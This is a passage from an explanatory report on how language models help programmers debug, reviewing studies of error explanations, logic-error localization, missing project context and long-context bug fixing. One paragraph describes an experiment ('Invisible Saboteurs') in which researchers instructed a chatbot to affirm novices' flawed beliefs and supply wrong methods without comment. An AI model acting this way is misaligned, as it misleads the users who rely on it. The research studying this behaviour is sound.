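A small sample is enough to explain Moraru and colleagues' result, because their trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. It explains Santos and Becker's result less well. The same 106 students did better with handwritten explanations, so the trial was large enough to detect a benefit from a good message.

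Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies measured different outcomes. Wang and colleagues' two main figures count attempts and repeated errors, while Santos and Becker measured time. A detailed message takes longer to read but can save an attempt. In *It's Complicated*, students who received GPT-5-mini feedback that described several problems without advice on fixing them needed fewer attempts than students without AI feedback, but took longer to reach a solution. GPT's messages could therefore reduce attempts in one trial and fail to save time in another.

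In the table, all three trials with students' own programs found some benefit, and the two with supplied programs found little or none. This is plausible because students already know what their own programs are for. With an unfamiliar program, they first have to work out what the code does, and a better error message won't save much of that time. But the two trials with supplied programs were also the smallest, and the 2024 classroom tool showed no clear improvement even though it worked on students' own submissions. The existing data can't separate the effect of whose program students worked on from these other differences.

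Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B explains errors much less accurately than larger models, so a stronger model might have done better in Moraru and colleagues' trial. In Santos and Becker's trial, a stronger model would not have produced more accurate fixes, because all of GPT-4's were already correct.

Researchers still largely don't know whether the models of 2026 help students more than earlier ones. *It's Complicated* followed a course that used three models in turn (o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5), but the students, the prompts and the rules for receiving feedback also changed. The GPT-5.5 period also had the least data, with 163 students in May and June 2026. To isolate the model's effect, a trial would have to randomly assign students in the same course to receive explanations from an old or a new model.

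Nienaltowski and colleagues (2008) found that longer error explanations did not help beginners. More recent evidence suggests the same but doesn't prove it. In *It's Complicated*, the odds that a student's next submission would be correct roughly halved with each additional 205 characters of feedback. However, a program with more serious problems may need a longer explanation and would be harder to fix regardless of the message. Mihaylova and colleagues' randomised comparison of formats avoids this problem, but the formats differed in content as well as length. In Moraru and colleagues' trial, the more skilled participants had their highest success rate with the longest messages. A direct test would give a random half of students shortened versions of the same explanations.

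Giving students the fix doesn't guarantee that they will finish sooner, as Santos and Becker's trial shows. The effect on learning is harder to judge, partly because the line between a hint and an answer is unclear for small errors. Zhou and colleagues designed their explanations to avoid explicit code corrections, but one of their examples told the student to add a semicolon at the end of a particular line, which is the whole answer when the error is a missing semicolon. None of these trials gave some students a full fix and others a hint for the same error, then tested both groups without help. So teachers who tell an assistant to withhold the answer are relying more on a reasonable theory of learning than on direct evidence.

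## Wrong results without an error message

A logic error produces no error message, so the programmer or the assistant has no line to start from. They have to work out what the program should do, what it does instead, and which line causes the difference.

This program should print the average of three scores:

```python
scores = [4, 6, 8]
total = 0
for i in range(1, len(scores)):
    total = total + scores[i]
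print(total / len(scores))
```

The average of 4, 6 and 8 is 6, but the program prints 4.666666666666667. Python counts positions in a list from 0, so the 4 is at position 0, and the loop skips it by starting at position 1. A trace of the variables shows the effect:

| Point in the program | `i` | `scores[i]` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | – | – | 0 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 6 | 6 |
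| After the second pass | 2 | 8 | 14 |

The last line then divides 14 by 3. Changing the 1 in `range(1, len(scores))` to 0 makes the loop include the 4, which brings the total to 18 and the average to 6.

As with the age program, the right fix depends on the intended result. If the first score were a practice attempt, the loop would be correct and the last line would be wrong, because it should divide 14 by 2 and print 7. It therefore helps to paste the text of the exercise along with the code.

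### Tracing a program without running it

A model that can't run code has to predict the trace as text. It might mistakenly start the loop at the 4, because most loops that add up a list start with the first item. It would then predict a total of 18 and an output of 6, which is what the programmer wanted, so the trace would hide the bug. The model could also continue to position 3, which doesn't exist, and predict a crash. In a longer list, a single wrong total would carry over into every later pass.

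A coding agent can run the program instead of guessing what it does. If it adds a line that prints `i` and `total` inside the loop, it will see two lines of output where there should be three. The agent still needs to know what the program should do.

The *CRUXEval* benchmark (2024) measures this kind of prediction with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one task the model receives a function and an input and has to predict the output, and in the other it receives the function and an output and has to find an input that produces it. The best open-source models of the time scored 44% on the first task and 47% on the second.

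Two years later, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on output prediction. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested whether models still score as well when the inputs change. They made ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and predicted every output correctly for only 56% of the functions. The smaller and older GPT-5 Nano stayed at 97%.

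It is unclear why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model from the same company. Spiess and colleagues suggest that the methods used to shrink Nano may have made it less dependent on familiar examples. The models may also have written different amounts of reasoning before their answers, because the researchers left each model at its default settings.

Reasoning made a very large difference in Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They published the test in October 2026, with 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard programming-contest problems. Each program had one input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. For the longer run, the models also had to predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. They could not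 run any code. The best of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the shorter run | 93% | 46% |
| Output of the longer run | 77% | 33% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 66% | 8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 64% | 13% |

In one program, a loop ran five times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one. A computer finishes either almost instantly, but a model working in text has to get every step right or find a shortcut. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the longer inputs also changed the values and the paths the programs took.

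These programs are much harder to trace than the one that averages scores. An assistant also doesn't always need a full trace to find a bug. Someone who knows that the program should average all the scores can spot the suspicious 1 without calculating any totals. This may be why the models that Daxerer and colleagues tested found nearly all the planted faults in short programs without running them.

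### Logic errors in students' programs

In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas and colleagues (2023) used 150 requests that students sent to the teachers of an online course at Aalto University in Finland. The course's teacher listed 275 faults in the students' programs, or almost two per program. Logic errors appeared in 72% of the requests and syntax errors in 8%.

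The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the exercise and the student's code. They left out the student's question because students rarely wrote more than that they were stuck. GPT-3.5 identified at least one real fault in 82% of the requests and every real fault in 55%. In 48%, it reported a fault that didn't exist. (The abstract's figures of 90%, 57% and 40% come from a first sample of 30 requests.) GPT-3.5 found every fault in 73% of the programs with a faulty loop, but in only 35% of those with a faulty condition, such as a wrong comparison in an `if` statement.

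Reasoning models have since become much better at finding the faulty line. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program Fault Localization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on three sets of 503 programs, which averaged 33 to 36 lines. They described a student whose program failed some tests, and asked each model to say what the code was meant to do and to rank the lines by how suspicious they were.

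The BugT set gives the cleanest comparison. Its C++ programs came from a Beijing university's internal network, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each program differed from a correct version by one line.

| Model | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in top five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 57% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26% | 55% |

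An older technique, which ranks lines by how often failing tests run them, put the faulty line in its top five for only 4% of these programs. On a set of Java programs from a contest website, o3 ranked the faulty line first in 62% of cases.

Results were very different on the third set, Codeflaws, where no model ranked the faulty line first in more than 22% of the C programs and o3 did no better than GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that the older models had seen some of these public programs in training, and that o3's reasoning sometimes led it to miss simple faults. Prior exposure might explain why GPT-3.5 kept up with o3, but not why every model did badly.

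Programs that are almost correct can be particularly difficult to debug. For *Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models* (2024), Heickal and Lan had ten people rate GPT-4's feedback on 15 student programs. The ratings were lower for programs that passed more than 80% of their tests than for those that passed less than 20%. One of the easier mistakes was a condition requiring a number to be both at most 10 and at least 20, which the code alone shows to be impossible. An almost correct program may fail only for one unusual input, and two of the raters mistook some of these programs for correct ones.

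*Evaluating LLM-Generated Feedback for Debugging Assistance in CS1* (2026) compared models with teaching assistants on seven programs with subtle logic errors. The models received the faulty code, a correct solution and failing test cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's feedback was so often misleading that the researchers dropped it. Other teaching assistants rated feedback from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in the top two for five of the seven programs. However, five of the seven responses to each program came from models, so a model could easily reach the top two by chance. When 80 students used the highest-rated feedback, the human-written feedback improved their ability to identify the bugs 2.5 times as much as the models' feedback did.

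### Faults that don't exist and faults that go unnoticed

A model can report a real bug and a nonexistent one in the same answer. In Hellas and colleagues' study, one student's program was meant to print a list in reverse, but its loop started one position beyond the end. GPT-3.5 explained this correctly, then told the student to remove a closing bracket that the program needed. It expressed uncertainty in fewer than ten of its 150 answers.

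Later models still make both kinds of mistake. In the course that Mihaylova and colleagues studied, students rated 31 GPT-4o messages poorly. Twelve of these criticised code that followed the course's own examples and wasn't wrong, seven reported no problem although the program was failing its tests, and four named the wrong fault. The sample contains only these poorly rated messages, so it can't be used to estimate how common bad feedback is.

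The wording of a question can affect how many faults a model misses and how many it reports falsely. Spiess and colleagues also tested inputs that make a function crash. With the original CRUXEval prompt, which doesn't mention crashes, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error for only 15% of these inputs and Gemini 3 Pro for 49%. A prompt with instructions to consider crashes and check data types raised these figures to 81% and 99%. But on inputs that run normally, the new prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 76%, partly because the model now predicted crashes that wouldn't happen. Gemini's accuracy on normal inputs didn't change. A question that assumes there is a bug may therefore produce more false reports from some models but not from others.

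Programs with several faults are harder to repair, even when each fault is simple. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted one to four single-line faults in working programs and asked nine models to repair them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 81% of the faults and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84%, but every model produced fewer working programs as the number of faults rose. In the half of the test that mostly involved calls to software libraries, the number of faults hardly affected the share that a model fixed, but more faults still meant a greater chance of missing at least one. A model that fixes each fault 80% of the time, independently of the others, will fix both faults in 64% of programs with two and all four in 41% of programs with four. In the other half, made from contest problems, the individual faults also became harder to fix as their number rose.

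The percentages would be higher on ordinary programs, because the researchers removed the examples that most models repaired perfectly. Still, it is worth looking for more faults after finding one. In the program that calculates an average, a second mistake in the last line could go unnoticed until somebody fixed the loop and ran the program again.

### When the user blames the wrong line

Users often include their own theory of what caused the bug. Someone who sees 4.67 might write, "The division is wrong, please fix it." An assistant that obeyed could divide by 2 instead of 3. The program would then print 7, which is still wrong, and would have two faults instead of one.

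*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a wrong diagnosis harms repairs, using 538 faulty Python solutions to programming problems. Each model tried to repair every program twice, once with a correct explanation of the bug and once with a confident instruction to change the wrong part of the code.

| Model | Fixed with correct diagnosis | Fixed with wrong diagnosis |
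|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The three open models (the last three in the table) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. One program called a function `to_back`, but the programmer had misspelled the name as `to_backt` when defining it. The wrong diagnosis placed the error in another function, which handled right turns. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that function and left the misspelling in place.

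When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the instruction identified the real cause, the models mostly answered that it didn't. The failures therefore came largely from following bad advice that the models could have rejected, so it may help to ask an assistant to assess a diagnosis before it changes any code.

The test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary conversations. The wrong diagnoses were written to sound like orders from a senior developer, and a beginner's guess is usually less forceful. The models also used little or no reasoning. Jaiswal and colleagues tried higher reasoning settings on a smaller sample and found no improvement, but they limited each answer to 5,000 tokens, and most models often reached the limit before writing any code. So their experiment can't show whether reasoning would help a model resist bad advice if it had enough tokens to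 finish.

An assistant that always agrees can also leave a beginner's misunderstanding in place. In an experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices had to fix faulty machine-learning code with a chatbot. In one version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm the user's beliefs even when they were flawed, and to supply a wrong method without comment if asked. According to the paper's title, such assistants mislead novices. Because the researchers imposed this behaviour, the experiment examines the effects of agreement but doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots agree with a mistake.

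### How much of the difficulty remains

For a short program with one fault and a clear description, a missing error message is now only a small obstacle. The models in Daxerer and colleagues' October 2026 test did far better than 2025 models did on BugT. But the tests differ in more than the models' age. On BugT, the models had to infer the code's purpose without a description. BugT's faults also came from real students, and planted faults may be easier to spot.

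Neither test resembles the requests from Aalto, where a typical program had about two faults and nobody told the model how many to look for. Giving those 150 requests to a current model would show how much of the improvement carries over to real students' programs, provided the requests weren't in its training data. For now, the evidence is strongest for single faults and weaker for programs with several faults, and for users who leave out the exercise or insist on the wrong cause.

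## What a chatbot misses when it sees only part of a project

In the age program, the crash comes one line after its cause, and anyone who pastes the program pastes both. Here the same mistake is spread over three files of a small shop program:

```python
# form.py
def read_quantity():
    return input("How many? ")
```

```python
# pricing.py
def cost_of(quantity):
    return 5 * quantity
```

```python
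# invoice.py
from form import read_quantity
from pricing import cost_of

total = 0
cost = cost_of(read_quantity())
total = total + cost
print("Total:", total)
```

A customer orders 3 items at a price of 5, so the total should be 15. But `input()` returns text, so form.py passes on the text "3". In pricing.py, Python then works out `5 * "3"`. It treats this as an instruction to repeat the text five times, and the result is "33333". The program stops only when invoice.py tries to add this text to a number:

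```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'
```

The stack trace points only to invoice.py, because the functions in the other two files had already finished.

Suppose the user pastes invoice.py and the error message into a chatbot. The name `cost` suggests a number, but the message shows that its value is text, so a reasonable answer is `total = total + int(cost)`. This removes the error, but the customer gets a bill for 33333.

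| Where the user adds `int()` | Total | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| invoice.py, around `cost` | 33333 | The bill |
| pricing.py, around `quantity` | 15 | The quantity is still text in any other file that uses it |
| form.py, around `input()` | 15 | Nothing |

A quick check might not expose the bad fix. If the price were 1, `1 * "3"` would give "3" and the total would be correct.

A chatbot could avoid the mistake by asking what `cost` contains or where it comes from. The user would still have to find the answer and paste it into the chat.

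### Choosing what to paste

The user needs to paste form.py, but someone who knows that has already partly located the bug. A user who doesn't know can trace the value of `cost` back to a function in pricing.py, which gets the quantity from a function in form.py. Tracing a value like this is most of the work of locating the cause, and it may be harder in a larger project. If one part of the program saves the quantity in a database and another reads it a week later, no function call connects the two.

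Beginners have particular trouble with this. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab et al., 2025) cites research in which students struggled to navigate large projects and to tell relevant code from irrelevant details. Experience doesn't remove the problem, as the example of the kernel developer who knew less than 5% of the code shows.

Even a user who pastes all three files leaves out information that could change the right fix:

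- Configuration: the price might come from a settings file. If it were 4.99 on one computer, Python would refuse to multiply text by a decimal number, and the program would crash in pricing.py instead.
- Library versions: advice that suits one version of a library can be wrong for another, as it was for some students in the web development course that Mihaylova and colleagues studied.
- Data: if some customers type "three", adding `int()` in form.py will cause a new crash.
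- Conventions: the project may already have a shared function for converting form input, which new code is supposed to use.
- Earlier decisions: form.py may return text on purpose, because another file checks it for letters before converting it.

### What students noticed in their own projects

Most evidence on how much missing context matters comes from students' own accounts of university projects. Students can usually tell that an answer didn't work, but they may be wrong about why.

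*Learning to Code with Context* (Borghoff, Minas and Schopp, 2025) reports a survey of a course at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in which teams of about seven students write a computer game in Java. The students first spend two weeks studying and extending a sample program, a 3D version of Battleship. Of the 49 students who took the course in autumn 2024, 38 answered the survey. Of those, 34 had used AI tools, and all 34 had used ChatGPT.

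According to Borghoff and colleagues, these tools could almost never give helpful answers about the sample program because they lacked information about its code and documentation. The survey supports a weaker conclusion. Nine students said they had used AI to understand the existing code; six of them reported inaccurate results and two reported missing context. Only two students had used it to look for bugs in the sample program, and both said it failed to understand the wider project. Many students still rated AI as helpful in this phase, which also included other kinds of work.

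More students used AI once they were writing their own games:

| Task | Students using AI | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, improving or understanding code | 28 | Incorrect code (10), unfamiliar libraries (6), project too large to supply (3) |
| Debugging | 20 | Unfamiliar libraries (5), incorrect output (3) |
| Documentation | 24 | Incorrect output (1) |

The incorrect code often didn't fit the project because ChatGPT or another tool had overlooked or misread existing parts of it. Documentation may have caused less trouble because describing a function usually requires little beyond its own code, which a student can easily paste in full.

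The unfamiliar libraries are a different problem. The games used jMonkeyEngine, a free 3D game engine that the models apparently had little information about. Pasting in more of the team's own code would not necessarily help, but the engine's documentation might.

*AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar limits described by students at the University of Melbourne. Teams of five built software for outside clients, and a tool sent their proposed code changes to a GPT model for review. The model received the changes and a checklist of possible defects, but not the rest of the project. In 2023, when the tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80 students wrote reflections on their experience of code review.

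Lack of context was the most prominent limitation in these reflections. One student wrote that without the full system architecture, ChatGPT could recommend incorrect fixes. Another doubted that it had enough context to judge logic errors. Students were more positive about its comments on naming, formatting and documentation, and some said it explained incorrect behaviour and sped up debugging. One would expect this pattern from a reviewer that sees only the changed code, where a badly chosen name is often visible but a conflict with another file is not. But GPT-3.5 was also weak at logic errors in short, complete programs, so missing context may not fully explain the pattern.

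Late in the 2023 course, several teams submitted nearly their entire repository for review at once. These requests exceeded the tool's limits and failed. Oliveira and colleagues interpret the submissions as over-reliance on the tool.

Users can get better at choosing context. In *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project*, Agrawal, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) followed 126 students at the National University of Singapore for 13 weeks. The students worked in 21 teams to build a program that analyses other programs. They had free access to ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside a code editor. About 7% of the final 582,117 lines of code came from these tools, and five teams used no code from them.

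The paper compares prompts from two teams. In an early prompt, a team asked in general terms how to check whether a condition followed the grammar of the language they were analysing. In a later one, a team included an existing class (a unit of code that groups data and functions), explained what input it received, and asked how to extend it. Over the term, the code in the teams' repositories became more similar to what ChatGPT had written. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to better prompts, though students may also have become more willing to accept code unchanged.

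Students reported using 26% of ChatGPT's code and 15% of Copilot's without any changes. They reported changing more than a tenth of the lines in 23% of ChatGPT's code and 30% of Copilot's. These figures measure how much students edited new code to fit it into a project, not how often the tools found a bug.

### Copilot in code that students didn't write

Copilot can access more of a project than a chatbot in a browser can, because it runs in the editor where the project is open. In the version students used in spring 2025, they could add particular files or the whole project to a question.

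In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied 71 advanced students at the University of California, San Diego. The students worked on IDLE, the simple code editor that comes with Python. IDLE has about 23,500 lines of code in 128 files. After a lecture on Copilot, the students had ten days to add a menu item that jumps to the place where a function is defined. A solution needs only about 30 new lines, but they first had to find where IDLE creates its right-click menu and work out how to connect the new code to it.

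After each stage, students said whether their trust in Copilot had changed:

| Stage | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, with a small exercise | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Ten-day project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

After the lecture, some students said they trusted Copilot more because it could use the project as context. After the project, 31% of the 26 students whose trust had fallen said that Copilot couldn't locate the right code. One had given it several files and then the entire code base, but it still didn't identify the file that needed the new menu item. The student eventually found the file by hand.

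On average, though, students agreed more strongly after the project than before it that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. Many also said that a competent programmer had to do some parts of the work. Shah and colleagues suggest that a harder task showed students both what Copilot could do and where it failed. The survey measured only trust, so it can't show whether students whose trust fell had received worse answers.

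In *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (Rani, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026), 179 students added an editing feature to JSON Crack, an open-source tool that displays structured data as a diagram. They rated Copilot's chat 3.8 out of 5 for usefulness, but its `/fix` command, which looks for bugs in code and suggests repairs, only 2.6. They also used `/fix` much less than chat, which may partly explain the low rating, and they may have asked for help with bugs in the chat instead. Rani and colleagues did not collect data on how well the students' code worked.

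Two smaller experiments did measure performance. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues had ten students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With Copilot, the students finished the first task in 35% less time, and their code passed an average of 6.3 of the 13 tests for each feature, compared with 4.2 without it.

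This appears to conflict with the complaints about missing context, but the instructions named the files students had to edit, so the researchers had already done much of the selection that users normally do. Every student also worked without Copilot first, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the application better by the second half of the session.

Qiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 graduate students and tested how well they understood the application after each half. Copilot again improved speed and test results, but the students' understanding did not improve significantly. A user who has added a feature without learning how the files fit together is still poorly prepared to choose which ones to show a chatbot when the next bug appears. Students who understood the application better were more likely to inspect code after writing it, but the study is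 too small to establish whether this habit improved their understanding.

With newer tools, users do less of the work of choosing which code to share. GitHub now lets them attach a whole repository to a conversation with Copilot, and VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* describes a search that finds code by meaning rather than exact words. Coding agents look for files themselves.

Beginners may benefit from this too. In autumn 2025, Akhmetov and Buchanan taught an introductory course to 11 students at Northeastern University's Vancouver campus, which they describe in *CS 1.5* (2026). They gave students projects of 2,000 to 3,000 lines with parts to complete, instead of having them write short programs from scratch. Students used Copilot and models such as Claude Opus 4.5 from the start, and learned to ask questions such as how a certain class interacts with the user interface.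 Akhmetov and Buchanan report that by week 12 the students were comfortable finding their way around large code bases.

The code given to students sometimes contained bugs, and many students chose to look for and fix them. Although they had an assistant that could explain the project, they found one bug by noticing that a function kept giving slightly higher probabilities than they had calculated on paper. This account covers one small class and has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the assistants contributed.

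### Assistants that look up a course's own code

A course can also give an assistant access to its materials, so that students don't have to paste them. After their survey, Borghoff and colleagues built one for the Battleship program. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt:

1. The software searches the course documents for passages close in meaning to the user's question.
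2. If the question concerns particular code, the model can request a lookup. One tool finds the file for a given class, another fetches its contents, and another lists its functions.
3. The software adds the results to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

The assistant can read the project but can't edit or run it. It works entirely on the university's own computers, for privacy reasons.

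Borghoff and colleagues tested it on two tasks from the course. One was to give ships of different lengths their own 3D models and show a plain box if no model was available. The other was to add background music with an on/off switch in the menu. They ran each task with 15 settings of one language model, mostly to vary how randomly it chose the next token, and then with six open language models of different sizes, for a total of 42 runs.

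In most runs, the code needed only limited corrections to work in the project. Devstral Small, with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced the most usable code, ahead of models several times larger. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, didn't complete the tasks.

These results look much better than the students' experience with ChatGPT, but the comparison is indirect. The test involved adding features rather than finding bugs, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. They also didn't run the same models without retrieval, so it's unclear how much of the success came from looking up the code. The second task originally included a volume slider, but the researchers dropped it because the assistant never produced a working one in early trials.

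In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students used an AI tutor during four weeks of an introductory course. They found it helpful, especially because its answers took account of their code and the exercise. This evidence comes mainly from surveys, and the study didn't measure whether students solved more problems or learned more.

Access to the right file didn't guarantee a correct answer from the Battleship assistant. In 14 of the 15 settings tests, its code called nonexistent functions or used other invented parts of the project. Often a model initially named the correct class but guessed what was in it. It corrected the code when the researchers told it to fetch the file, so the user still had to notice that it was guessing. The researchers left these early mistakes out of their count.

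Another error persisted even when the lookup worked. A new menu item in Battleship needs a text label in a separate resource file. According to the assistant's logs, it had retrieved the relevant documentation, but the answers from five of the six models didn't mention adding the label. Only Qwen3-235B's answer mentioned changing the resource file, and its solution still needed other corrections.

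## Why supplying the whole project is not enough

A user who doesn't know which files matter could paste all of them. This works for the small shop program, whose three files total about a dozen lines. A larger project may not fit into the context window, and even if it does, the model may not use all of it well.

### How much fits

The token counts below are illustrative and again assume ten tokens per line.

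| Program | Lines | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A course exercise | 40 | 400 |
| IDLE, the editor that students extended with Copilot | 23,500 | 235,000 |
| A large project | 200,000 | 2 million |
| The kernel in Li and Coblenz's study | More than 1 million | More than 10 million |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That is enough for about 92,000 lines of code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, and *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists the same size for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of these models could fit IDLE in their windows, but at most half of the 200,000-line project. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, couldn't fit even IDLE.

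Real projects are often too big as well. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and similar requests from 12 widely used Python projects. Only 21% of the tasks came with a project that fitted into two million tokens, the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers removed comments, tests and files in other languages, 85% fitted, but a comment or a test may be the only record of what the code should do. Most projects are much smaller, though. Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that 98% of GitHub repositories would fit into two million tokens.

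Long prompts are also expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and twice that for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Sending the maximum input once would cost about $18, compared with less than half a cent for the 40-line exercise. Further questions about the same code can cost less, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has stored from an earlier request.

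### Fitting the text in and using it

Language models select which parts of their input to use through a calculation called attention. For each token, the model scores the tokens before it by their estimated relevance, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model produces next.

The weights have a fixed total, so every additional token takes a share. Suppose one token gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other. In a prompt of 400 tokens it would get 71% of the total, but in a prompt of a million tokens it would get only 0.1%. This example shows why length could matter but not how much, because real models make many such calculations in parallel and can learn to give a relevant token far more than 1,000 times the weight of others.

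In a software project, many of the other tokens also look relevant. A larger version of the shop program might have a second function called `read_quantity`, for deliveries from suppliers, which correctly converts its input to a number. A model that relied on this second function by mistake would conclude that the quantity was already a number and look for the bug elsewhere.

A model may also need to connect several lines to explain a bug. For the shop's crash, these are the `input()` in form.py, the multiplication in pricing.py and the addition in invoice.py. In a prompt containing a whole project, hundreds of thousands of tokens might separate them.

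The best-known early evidence of such problems is a 2023 paper, *Lost in the Middle*, which reported that models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near the beginning or end. *ContextSniper* (2026) still cites this finding as a reason for coding agents to select code rather than rely on large context windows, but the models in the original experiments are now several generations old.

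Jiang and colleagues tested whether the position of the relevant files affects bug fixing, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and million-token prompts. The model fixed 32% of the bugs when the files it had to change came first, 26% when they came last and 28% when they were placed randomly. The beginning was the best position, but the end was no better than a random one, so the results only partly match the 2023 pattern. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain them.

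### Fixing bugs in longer and longer prompts

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 real bugs from public Python projects, in six groups of 100, with prompts from 32,000 to one million tokens. Each prompt contained the bug report, the files the developers changed to fix the bug, and enough randomly chosen files from the same project to reach the intended length. A 32,000-token prompt had about eight files, and a million-token prompt had about 200. The model had to write a patch that passed all the tests for that bug.

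| Bugs fixed | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A dash means there is no result for that model at that length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, held steady up to 256,000 tokens, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed almost no bugs at that length. Models therefore differ in how much text they can use well, and that amount can be much smaller than the context window.

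Each group contained different bugs, so the longer prompts may also have had harder bugs. The million-token group came from only seven projects, so a few difficult projects could have lowered its scores.

The same models did much better at answering questions about code. Rando and colleagues wrote 443 four-option multiple-choice questions from GitHub discussions and gave the models the full repository. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75% correctly with prompts of 32,000 tokens and 70% with prompts of a million. GPT-4.1's score rose from 73% to 80%, although it could fix hardly any bugs at any length. GPT-4.1's main difficulty with fixing bugs was evidently not reading a long prompt.

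The required form of the answer may have made the task harder. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but a standard patch names the file, gives the line numbers of each change, and lists the lines to remove and add. If these details don't match the real file, the computer can't apply the patch, even if the idea behind it is right.

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, found even lower scores on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They filled a 64,000-token prompt with the pieces of code whose words best matched the bug report, and made sure it included every file the real fix had changed. Each model then had one attempt to write a patch. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none.

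They also ran GPT-5-nano as an agent that used typed commands to explore and edit the project, and it fixed 31% of the bugs. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which they tested only as agents, fixed 30% and 15%. Successful runs mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, since an agent can search the project and read only part of it. Failed runs tended to be longer, but Raju and colleagues point out that length may not have caused the failures, because harder bugs also take more steps.

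The length of the prompt may explain only part of the difference between 31% and zero. An agent can run its code, see an error and try again, while the model with the long prompt had a single attempt. Many of the failed patches also had formatting mistakes or contained changes to files that didn't exist. In a patch for Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, GPT-5-nano gave line numbers that ran past the end of the patch. The researchers didn't test the same one-attempt task with a short prompt, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes GPT-5-nano would have made anyway.

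Both models that received the long prompt are small. GPT-5-nano was the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and Qwen3-Coder-30B uses only about a tenth of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

### Longer files and more faults

Accuracy can fall long before a prompt nears the limit of the context window. In *RepoDebug*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted faults, from missing brackets to calls to the wrong function, in real files from GitHub projects in eight programming languages. A model received one file and a list of possible fault types, and had to name the type, give the line numbers and write the corrected lines. It never saw the rest of the project, even though some faults affected other files.

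Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the ten models. It found at least one faulty line in 21% of cases in files of up to 500 tokens, and in 13% across all files of up to 10,000 tokens. It correctly repaired 11% of faults in the first group and 8% in the second. The second group appears to include the short files, so the decline for long files alone is probably steeper.

The number of faults had a more complicated effect:

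| Faults in the file | Found at least one | Expected if each had an 11% chance | Found all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
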